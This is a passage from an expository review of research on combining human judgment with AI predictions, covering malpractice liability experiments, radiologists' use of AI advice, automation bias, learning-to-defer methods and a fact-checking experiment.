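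In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found it, 72.9% did, according to the November news report *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). In the other case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

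A radiologist who had dismissed a correct warning was thus 46% more likely to lose the brain bleed case than one who had missed the bleed along with the AI. That is slightly more than the 42% penalty that was enough to make the doctor in the earlier example follow every flag. The comparison is rough because the 42% is a share of the whole harm of a miss, and doctors also care about the patient's health, which a verdict does not change.

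Other experiments were about treatment instead of diagnosis. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), US adults judged a doctor who chose a chemotherapy dose for a patient with ovarian cancer after an AI recommended either the standard dose or a much higher one. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7, with higher ratings implying less liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

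| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

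For the same dose, all four groups rated doctors higher for following the AI than for rejecting its advice, although the difference was not statistically significant for German physicians judging the standard dose or German adults judging the nonstandard one. All four groups gave the lowest ratings to doctors who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose, because these doctors departed from both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it received similar ratings. A doctor who overrides unusual advice in order to follow normal practice may therefore face little extra liability.

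Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the pattern among US adults lasted from 2020 to 2023. But the advantage of having followed the AI shrank from 1.22 to 0.42 points for both doses. The two experiments recruited people from different survey panels, so the decline may not reflect a change in public opinion.

None of these experiments involved a real trial, with opposing experts and a jury that deliberates. Experts told Bettelheim that there are few legal precedents, and most malpractice claims that could reach a jury settle first, though the likely verdict influences the settlement. The experiments also start from a patient who has already come to harm, so they can't measure the credit a doctor gets for correctly overriding a machine, or how often an override prevents harm. A doctor who is confident that the machine is wrong may reduce their overall legal risk by overriding it, because an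 unharmed patient has no reason to sue.

They also do not show that doctors change their decisions. Bettelheim reports Bernstein's concern that doctors will practise "defensive medicine" and order scans they consider unnecessary. In the model, this amounts to accepting false alarms to avoid being wrong alone.

### Changing the stakes

Lagziel and Tsodikovich suggest adjusting the liability for errors or the reward for correct decisions until the decision maker gains most by being as accurate as possible. The adjustment need not be exact. If the person is 80% accurate, the machine is 76% accurate and the prior is still 60%, the person will use both signals at any dissent ratio between 0.53 and 1.19. A ratio of one always works in their model, so a regulator who could achieve it would not need to know how accurate the person and the machine are.

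Not every reduction in liability moves the ratio towards one. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. The association also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for its harmful errors. Such protection would mainly cover doctors who followed a wrong prediction. If it did not also cover doctors who wrongly overrode a correct one, doctors would have relatively more to lose by contradicting the machine.

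If the stakes are neutral at first and a shield raises the payoff for being wrong together from −1 to 0, the dissent ratio falls from 1 to 0.5. The person in the example then copies the 76% accurate machine, and joint accuracy falls from 81.4% to 76%. There may still be good reasons for the shield, such as fairness to doctors who had no say in choosing the product. To avoid the loss of accuracy, the law would also have to protect doctors who override a prediction for sound reasons.

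Lower liability could also reduce effort. In the effort example, suppose finding the best option were worth 0.4 to the person instead of 0.8, because someone else paid for failures. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the person's effort would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the joint success rate from 70% to 60%.

Hospitals can also change what jurors learn about the doctor's work. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's group asked 282 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, only 52.9% did. The second workflow is the sequential design from the first section, and it also gives the hospital a record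 of the doctor's independent judgment. But it takes more time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether it protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

Telling jurors about the AI's errors can also help doctors. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. By itself, this drop would again favour doctors who agree with the machine. Bettelheim reports that disclosing error rates also helped doctors who had disagreed with it, so the effect on the dissent ratio depends on which group benefits more.

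Changing the law would not remove the personal discomfort of being wrong after contradicting the machine. Lagziel and Tsodikovich point to research on tennis umpires, covered in a later section, as evidence that people dislike it when a machine overrules them, even when they don't expect a lawsuit.

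## Experiments: how people weigh a machine's prediction against their own judgment

Controlled experiments measure how much weight people actually give a machine's prediction, whereas the theory describes an ideal decision maker. Researchers choose cases with known answers and randomize when participants see a prediction, so they can attribute differences in the decisions to the prediction. They can also deliberately show wrong predictions, which would be dangerous in a clinic.

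Experiments leave out some things that matter in practice. No patient suffers when a participant makes a mistake. Most participants use the machine for a few hours at most, which gives them little time to learn its weaknesses. They also see only what is in the file, so a doctor can't notice that a patient looks worse than the test results suggest. An experiment may therefore understate what people can add to a machine's prediction.

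### Radiologists and chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The machine was CheXpert, an algorithm that learned from about 224,000 X-rays to estimate the probability of each of several conditions. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the machine's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the machine had.

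For each patient, the radiologists gave their own probability that each condition was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. To determine the true answer, the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%.

To estimate the weights, the researchers had to know what a radiologist would have said about the same patient without the machine. One group of 33 radiologists therefore judged each of 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 judged 50 patients first without the machine and then with it. The remaining 159 saw each patient only once.

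The machine was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of radiologist and machine would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When the radiologists saw the machine's probabilities, the average distance between their answers and the machine's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

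Gains in some cases and losses in others roughly cancel out in the average. The radiologists improved when the machine's probability was below 20% and got worse when it was between about 20% and 60%. The machine's prediction also helped radiologists who were unsure without it, and harmed the performance of those who were already confident that the condition was absent.

### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

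Agarwal and colleagues summarise the radiologists' behaviour with a version of the log-odds rule:

log-odds after advice = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × machine's evidence.

The radiologist's log-odds already include the prior. The machine's evidence is the log-odds of its probability minus the prior log-odds. If the two signals were conditionally independent, the radiologist's log-odds and the machine's evidence should each have a weight of 1.

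Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's probability of having it at 10%, and the machine predicts 60%. The radiologist would move to 40% with weights of 1, but moves only to 19% with the estimated weights.

Giving the machine's prediction too little weight can't by itself explain why advice did harm. A person who adjusts in the right direction but not far enough ends up between their first probability and the ideal one. If they cross the threshold for treatment, the ideal probability is also on the other side, so any change of decision is an improvement.

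The harm has to come from something else, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to shared evidence. The radiologists and the machine looked at the same X-rays. Even among patients with the same true answer, radiologists who had not seen the machine's probability tended to give higher probabilities where the machine did. The researchers compared three models of how radiologists used the advice. In the model that fit best by far, radiologists treated the machine's signal as independent of their own. Amin and colleagues study this correlation neglect in theory.

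This mistake can make a person revise their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the prior is still 20%, the radiologist sees a worrying shadow and puts the probability at 70%, and the machine predicts 40%. Because 40% is higher than the prior, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence becomes more worried and, with the estimated weights, raises the estimate to 73%. But if the machine usually gives more than 40% to X-rays that look this suspicious, its prediction is reassuring and the radiologist should lower the estimate.

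Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' unaided assessments by what would happen if someone treated the machine's evidence as independent and gave it full weight. The table shows how much the machine's prediction actually changed the average error. Error is the distance between the reported probability and the true answer (0 or 1), and it averaged 0.22 across the whole experiment.

| Effect of treating the machine's evidence as independent | Share of assessments | Change in error with advice |
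|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by how common they are, the three changes add up to almost zero, which matches the lack of improvement on average.

Some of the machine's evidence was already in the radiologists' own reading, so giving its prediction full weight, about four times the estimated 0.26, would have counted that evidence twice. When the researchers counted only the evidence that was new to the radiologist, the estimated weight was 0.53, although that model fitted the data less well. More trust in the machine would also make radiologists' judgments worse in the cases where they move in the wrong direction.

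Radiologists varied widely, and 48% did better with the machine than without it. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. They cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. Overconfidence can also lead people to underuse a machine, as in the fact-checking experiment in the next section.

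The experiment's main weakness is that its "true" answers are the opinions of five specialists. A correct detection by the machine that all five missed would count as an error. The results were similar under several other definitions of the true answer, including one restricted to cases where the specialists' verdict was clear. A bonus for accuracy also made no significant difference. But the algorithm dates from 2019, and radiologists might have less to add to a better one.

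### The same weight in every case

A single pair of weights describes the average case, but the right weights depend on whether the person knows something the machine doesn't. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) argue that people tend to overlook this and average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights every time.

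For example, suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of a product, while the manager expects 140. If the manager expects more because of a promotion that is missing from the algorithm's data, the final forecast should be close to 140. If the manager has only a hunch based on the same sales records the algorithm used, the forecast should be close to 100. A manager who always averages the two numbers would forecast 120 both times, relying too much on the algorithm in the first case and too little in the second.

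Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied how people weigh an algorithm's prediction against their own by asking people online to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Giving the algorithm's prediction the same weight every time raised participants' errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it used them. This helped people judge when they had information to add, and reduced errors by 25%.

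A third experiment discouraged averaging altogether and encouraged participants to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information. Errors fell by 34%. The manager in the example would start from 100 and add an estimate of the extra sales from the promotion. This also reduces double counting, because the manager's reading of the sales records no longer enters the forecast.

These experiments concerned quantities, but people can make the same mistake in yes-or-no decisions. For example, a machine may have a patient's X-ray but no record of what the patient told the doctor. The doctor would then be wrong to give a suspicion based on the X-ray as much weight against the machine's prediction as one based on the conversation. To avoid this, the doctor needs to know what data the machine has, which a hospital could easily display beside each prediction.

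### Following wrong advice

The radiologists gave the machine too little weight on average, but in other experiments people followed predictions they should have rejected. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

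A wrong answer that matches wrong advice doesn't prove that the advice caused the error, because the case may also mislead people who get no advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians with an AI assistant gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who couldn't see the AI's diagnosis made the same error in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant. Even if the advice accounted for all of it, the advice would have caused fewer than a third of the 29 errors.

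In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would correct a machine when the outcomes of their own decisions contradicted it. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered.

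In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Drug | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
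|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own decisions helped make the labels look right. They gave the effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 patients would recover on average, compared with about 14 of the 30 in the other group. To notice this effect, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients who had the same label. In the earlier theory of a doctor supervising a machine, the doctor failed to learn because some outcomes stayed hidden. Here the physicians saw every outcome, and most still didn't correct the machine.

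Only the difference between the two labels, about 20 points in each experiment, is evidence of the AI's influence, because people often believe a useless drug works when most patients recover anyway, and there was no group without labels for comparison. As Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, it may also be reasonable to follow a classification when one knows nothing else about the disease. That could justify the physicians' early decisions, but it is a weaker defence of the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

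### When a machine gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system malfunctioning. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

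In the first block, the physicians were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the machine. In the last block, the machine was wrong about every recording, so the physicians were right only when they overrode it. They did so 58% of the time and agreed with it in the other 42% of cases.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned on their own that the machine had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Yet they could have noticed it without knowing the right answers, from how often they disagreed with the machine. If a physician is right 80% of the time and the machine 96%, and their errors are unrelated, they should disagree on about two recordings in ten. If the machine is always wrong, they would disagree on about eight. Such a rise shows that something has changed, though not whether the physician or the machine is at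 fault. A hospital can track disagreements across all its physicians, so it could spot the change sooner than any one of them.

Experience made no difference to these results, unlike in the mammogram experiment. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) also cites studies where experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice. The heart-sound experiment had 48 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience.

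### Judging before seeing the advice

A common proposal for preventing blind agreement is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Half the physicians in the heart-sound experiment did this, and it didn't help. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the prediction first.

The physicians who judged first gave first answers that were about as accurate in each of the four blocks, but their confidence in those answers fell. From the second block on, their answers became less accurate after they saw the machine's prediction. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the frequent disagreements made the physicians doubt themselves instead of the machine, perhaps because they had heard that it was 96% accurate.

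In the last block, the researchers also paired each heart sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction. The physicians who judged first saw these mismatched pictures before receiving advice, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, which suggests that the mismatch itself did not confuse them much.

Other evidence suggests that it makes little difference whether people judge before or after seeing the machine's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order affected the radiologists' accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Final accuracy was similar whether or not people judged first. The judge-first group did somewhat better relative to a baseline, the accuracy of the better of the person and the machine, because that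 baseline was slightly lower in their group.

### The wrong amount of reliance, or the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues measure the two losses using the cases where the person and the machine disagree. They calculate how often the person sided with the machine, then how accurate an ideal decision maker would be if they had to side with it equally often but could choose the cases. The loss from relying on the machine too much or too little is the difference in accuracy between this decision maker and an ideal one without that restriction. The loss from relying on it in the wrong cases is the difference between the restricted decision maker and the real person.

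The doctor and the algorithm in the first section disagree about 252 of 1,000 patients. An ideal decision maker overrides the algorithm for the 116 patients whom only the algorithm flags, and gets 900 patients right. Suppose a real doctor overrides the algorithm only 58 times, half for these patients and half for patients whom only the doctor suspects. If the overrides in each group are right at the usual rate for that group, the doctor gets about 868 patients right. An ideal decision maker limited to 58 overrides would use them all for patients whom only the algorithm flags, and would get 890 right. The real doctor therefore gets about 32 fewer patients right than the ideal decision maker with no limit, 10 because of overriding too rarely and 22 because of overriding in the wrong cases.

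Guo and colleagues used the distinction to reinterpret an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people followed it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations didn't reduce that loss.

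A reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews found that people who were told how accurate the AI was made better decisions than people who saw its reasons highlighted in the text. Both groups lost a similar amount by relying on the AI too much or too little overall, but those who knew its accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two would barely have beaten it, so the experiment had little chance of producing complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone.

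These figures probably overstate the loss from choosing the wrong cases. When every review or question is different, the main version of the method assumes the ideal decision maker knows too much about who was right on each. Guo and colleagues say that a more cautious version, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

How often people follow the machine can still matter. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), five cardiologists looked for a narrowed heart valve on ultrasound scans. None of them consistently accepted the AI's recommendation, and those who accepted it more often generally improved more. The improvement was statistically significant for two of them, but not for the five on average.

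### Combining answers by confidence

To know when to follow a machine, people need some clue about who is right, and confidence is an obvious one. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) describes an early experiment on pairs of people by Bahrami and colleagues (2010). Each person judged which of six visual patterns had the highest contrast, and pairs who disagreed talked it over. Pairs outperformed their better member only if the two were similarly accurate. Their joint decisions fitted a model that weights each person's opinion in proportion to their confidence.

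Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, reached a similar conclusion about people and image-recognition software. Combining their predictions can be more accurate than using either alone only if the gap between their accuracies is small enough. The more closely their confidence is correlated, the smaller that gap must be, because neither can correct the other much when both are unsure about the same images.

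Confidence is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Psychologists call this property metacognitive sensitivity. Li and Steyvers measure it by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Even a perfectly calibrated machine lacks this sensitivity if it reports the same confidence every time. Engineers can often correct poor calibration after the machine is built, but they usually have to change the machine itself to improve sensitivity.

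Their model starts with a person who is right with probability c in every case. The machine is right with probability a. Its confidence, in log-odds, follows one normal distribution when it is right and another when it is wrong, and the averages of the two are d standard deviations apart. The rule follows the machine whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than the person. Joint accuracy is then

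c[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + d)] + a[1 − Φ(r)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r = [logit(c) − logit(a)]/d − d/2, with logit meaning log-odds. The first square bracket is the share of cases that the rule leaves to the person, and the last term is the share in which it follows the machine and the machine is right.

In this model, a person can make better decisions with a less accurate machine than with a more accurate one. The table shows two machines, each paired with a person who is right 75% of the time.

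| | Machine with informative confidence | More accurate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 70% | 80% |
| Chance that a right answer has more confidence than a wrong one | 92% | 64% |
| Cases left to the person | 39% | 24% |
| Machine's accuracy in the other cases | 94% | 84% |
| Joint accuracy | 86% | 81% |

As in the earlier examples of varying confidence, the gain depends on the person staying accurate when the machine is unsure.

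Li and Steyvers tested the model on data from people and image-recognition programs that had labelled the same distorted photographs. They applied the rule to simulated pairs of one person and one program, and higher sensitivity in either improved joint accuracy. The program's sensitivity had about half the effect that the model predicted (a regression coefficient of 0.07 rather than 0.15). They report 4,000 pairs from 200 participants and 20 programs, but also say that 145 people took part.

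Neither member of these simulated pairs had the other's answer, so the results show how well a formula can use confidence ratings, and people may not use them as well. When the machine is unsure, the rule leaves the decision to the person. The radiologists' probability estimates became less accurate when they saw the machine's uncertain predictions.

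## Experiments: automating some cases and handing people the rest

Seeing the machine's predictions made some of the radiologists' judgments worse. A hospital can limit this harm with selective automation, where the machine decides some cases alone and people decide the rest. Whether this helps depends on how the hospital divides the cases and how well people judge the ones they receive.

### Learning when to hand over a case

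Under the simplest rule, the machine hands over to a person every case where its confidence falls below a fixed level. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) object in *Predict Responsibly* that this rule ignores how good the person is at those cases. They imagine a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide these cases even when its confidence is low.

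They call their alternative "learning to defer", meaning that the machine defers to the person. The machine learns from past cases that include both the person's decisions and the true answers, so it can estimate where the person does better. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that when all errors are equally harmful, the best rule is to hand over a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right. For example, if the machine is 70% confident about a patient, a doctor should decide if doctors are right about 75% of similar patients, but the machine should decide if they are right about only 65%.

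Mozannar and Sontag train a program's predictions together with its rule for handing cases to people, so that a program with limited data can concentrate on the cases where people are weak. In one test, they used the error rates of real annotators to simulate a person labelling small photographs. Alone, this simulated person was correct 95.2% of the time. The program kept 52% of the photographs and labelled 99.2% of those correctly, which brought joint accuracy to 96.3%. These figures imply that the simulated person labelled only 93% of the remaining photographs correctly, so the program had kept many of the easy ones.

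Madras and colleagues also used simulated decision makers. One had information that the program lacked but made extra errors on some groups of people, so it was less accurate than the program overall. The best way of dividing cases between the two was still more accurate than either alone.

Dividing cases between a machine and a person can't achieve everything that combining their signals can. In the earlier example of the mirrored scans, neither the machine nor the technician alone could tell which side a tumour was on, but together they were right 90% of the time. If a hospital gave each scan to only one of them, it would get only half right, no matter how it divided the scans. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give a similar example with four possible answers. They propose that the program ask the person for the missing information and then make the prediction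 itself.

### Why the cases have to differ

Dividing the cases helps only if each party is better at some of them. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove this in a model with several types of case, assuming that the joint error on each type lies between the person's error and the machine's. Under this assumption, complementarity is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the person gives the machine's prediction the same weight on every type.

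In their example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. There are two equally common types of patient, and the doctor gives their own judgment a weight of 25% for type 1 and 75% for type 2.

| | Doctor's error, type 1 | Algorithm's error, type 1 | Doctor's error, type 2 | Algorithm's error, type 2 | Joint error |
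|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller differences | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Larger differences | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The pair achieves complementarity only in the second row, although both rows have the same average errors and weights. If the doctor in the first row gave their own judgment 90% weight for type 1 and 10% for type 2, the joint error would be 0.79, which is worse than either party alone.

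The condition that Donahue and colleagues derive amounts to a formula for the reduction in error compared with the machine alone:

gain = covariance of the person's weight with the person's advantage − average weight × the person's average disadvantage.

The person's advantage on a type is the machine's error minus the person's. The covariance is high when people rely on themselves on the types where they make fewer errors than the machine. It is 0.100 in the first row and 0.175 in the second. Subtracting the second term, which is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 in both rows, gives a loss of 0.025 for the first pair and a gain of 0.050 for the second. Handing all type 1 patients to the algorithm and all type 2 patients to the doctor would do better still, with an error of 0.425 in the first row and 0.275 in the second.

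Both parties can find the same type difficult. In another example from Donahue and colleagues, both make larger errors on type 1, but the doctor's error there is much larger. The joint error is again 0.45, because the result depends on how much the difference between the two parties varies.

The average error can fall even when the error for some patients rises. In the second row, type 2 patients face an error of 0.46, compared with 0.35 with the doctor alone. If the types correspond to ethnic groups, for example, one group gets worse decisions while another gets better ones. Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity always leaves at least one group with no benefit. They describe that group as worse off than with the unaided person, but their proof doesn't show this. If the doctor alone judged type 2 patients, their error would stay at 0.35.

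Their assumption about the joint error also rules out cases where two signals corroborate each other, such as two flags for a rare disease. Dividing cases or averaging judgments can therefore bring a gain only if there is variation between cases, but combining independent evidence can bring one without it.

### People's accuracy depends on what they receive

Learning-to-defer methods usually assume that a person's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by asking 226 people to each classify 150 pictures of galaxies as "smooth" or "non-smooth". People who saw mostly one class were less accurate on that class than people who saw a more balanced set.

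Airport screeners can make the opposite mistake and overlook rare weapons. Based on an exploratory analysis, Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix of classes and began to doubt their answers, like students who have ticked "B" several times in a row. The problem could arise in practice, because programs tend to hand over cases from the classes with the fewest training examples. When the researchers removed most examples of one class of galaxy from the training data, that class made up about 90% of the handed-over pictures under two of the three methods they tried.

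People may also decide differently once they know why they were given a case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method that accounts for this and tests it on fact-checking.

### One curve for dividing the cases

Their method needs one measurement of people's behaviour, V(x). This is the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing a machine's calibrated probability x that the answer is "yes". Researchers can estimate this curve by showing people many probabilities and recording how often they are right at each.

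The machine alone would answer "yes" if x is above one half and "no" if it is below, so its probability of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. The machine should decide alone wherever V(x) is lower than this probability. For example, if people who see a prediction of 90% are right only 85% of the time, the machine should decide those cases. If people who see 55% are right 64% of the time, people should decide those cases.

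An ideal decision maker could always match the machine by following it, so V(x) would never fall below the machine's accuracy. In this model, automation improves accuracy only because people use predictions badly. If one type of error is more harmful than the other, a hospital can compare weighted errors instead of accuracy.

### How much of the prediction to show

The shape of the curve determines whether people should see the exact probability. Suppose the machine gives 40% in half of the cases and 80% in the other half, and people who see these figures are right 62% and 78% of the time, or 70% on average. The hospital could instead tell them only the average probability, 60%. Showing only the average is better if people who see 60% are right 72% of the time, but worse if they are right 66% of the time.

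The first situation is typical of a convex curve, one that never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. If V(x) is convex, people should see the exact probability in every case they decide. But the curve may bulge upwards if people stop looking carefully once they see a confident prediction. This loss of effort, which Athey and colleagues describe theoretically, can make a vaguer prediction more useful.

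Once researchers know V(x) and how often the machine gives each probability, they can calculate the accuracy of any such policy without testing it. For example, suppose the machine labels every statement with a probability above 58% as true and people judge the rest without seeing its predictions. In the fact-checking experiment, people who judged every statement unaided were correct on about 61% of the statements this policy would leave to people. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this policy, but they predict that people would be correct on about 65% of those statements if they knew how few of them were true.

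These calculations assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability x that a message conveys, not on the message's wording or on which predictions it covers. The assumption can hold even if people weigh evidence badly or put in less effort when the machine is confident, as long as both effects depend only on x.

When the person and the machine share evidence, the probability in the machine's message may not determine how accurate the person is. Suppose they have exactly the same evidence. If the machine's prediction is 50%, the person doesn't know the answer either and is right half the time. But a message of "50%" could also cover a group of cases in which the machine is certain of "yes" in half and certain of "no" in the other half. The person would then be certain too, and right every time. The message is the same in both situations, so no single value of V(0.5) can describe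 the person's accuracy.

### The fact-checking experiment

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 US adults made 45,030 judgments about whether statements were true or false. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database that annotators had built from Wikipedia, and 65.4% of them were true. The machine was GPT-4o, then a leading language model, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities against the database's labels. Participants saw the probability for each statement, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o had no web access, so people could find evidence it lacked.

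The participants were right 73.5% of the time and the machine 73.3%, but there were large differences between cases. The table shows estimates from the first stage at three probabilities.

| Machine's probability that the statement is true | Person who sees it | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did worse than the machine when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and better in between. The curve of people's accuracy against the machine's probability was close to convex. The best policy was therefore to let the machine decide alone outside that range and to show people its exact probability inside it.

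In the second stage, in September 2024, another 2,000 people tested five policies. Each person judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Accuracy predicted from stage one | Accuracy in stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Automation, with advice on the remaining cases | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automation, without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Advice on every case | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Advice on every case, but only three possible probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
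| People alone | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Automating some cases and giving people advice on the rest achieved complementarity: it was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the machine alone and 6.0 points more accurate than people alone. Having people decide every case with advice did not achieve complementarity, since they were less accurate than the machine, but the advice still helped them. Showing people one of three probabilities, similar to a red, yellow or green light, worked as well as showing the exact figure.

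After the machine had decided the cases it was confident about, giving people advice on the rest produced a gain of only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The machine's predictions in those remaining cases were all fairly close to one half, so they gave people little information. People who received no advice did know, however, that 57% of the statements they were judging were true.

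The method predicted accuracy to within 1.6 points for all five policies, but two of the errors were statistically significant. People with advice on every case did worse than in the first stage under the same policy, which reflects a difference between the stages rather than a failure of the method's main assumption. People alone did better than predicted, probably because the statements the machine was sure about were also slightly easier for people. This slightly violates the assumption, but the best policy is likely to be the same without this violation.

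Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how accurate a formula could be if it combined the machine's probability with the answers of people who had seen that probability. It would be right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% from dividing the cases between people and the machine. For these participants and this machine, a better way of combining the two would therefore add little.

That result may not carry over to experts. The participants were laypeople, and without advice they did only 3.5 points better than someone who called every statement true. A radiologist who knows a patient's history may have much more to add when the machine is confident.

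### Too much faith in one's own evidence

When participants contradicted confident predictions, they may have trusted the machine too little or themselves too much. Their decisions alone can't show which, because their choice in a disagreement depends only on how much they trust the machine relative to themselves.

Participants appeared overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. To separate the two causes, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers people gave without advice to estimate how informative people's own evidence was. They then compared how people with advice combined that evidence with the machine's prediction to how an ideal decision maker would have.

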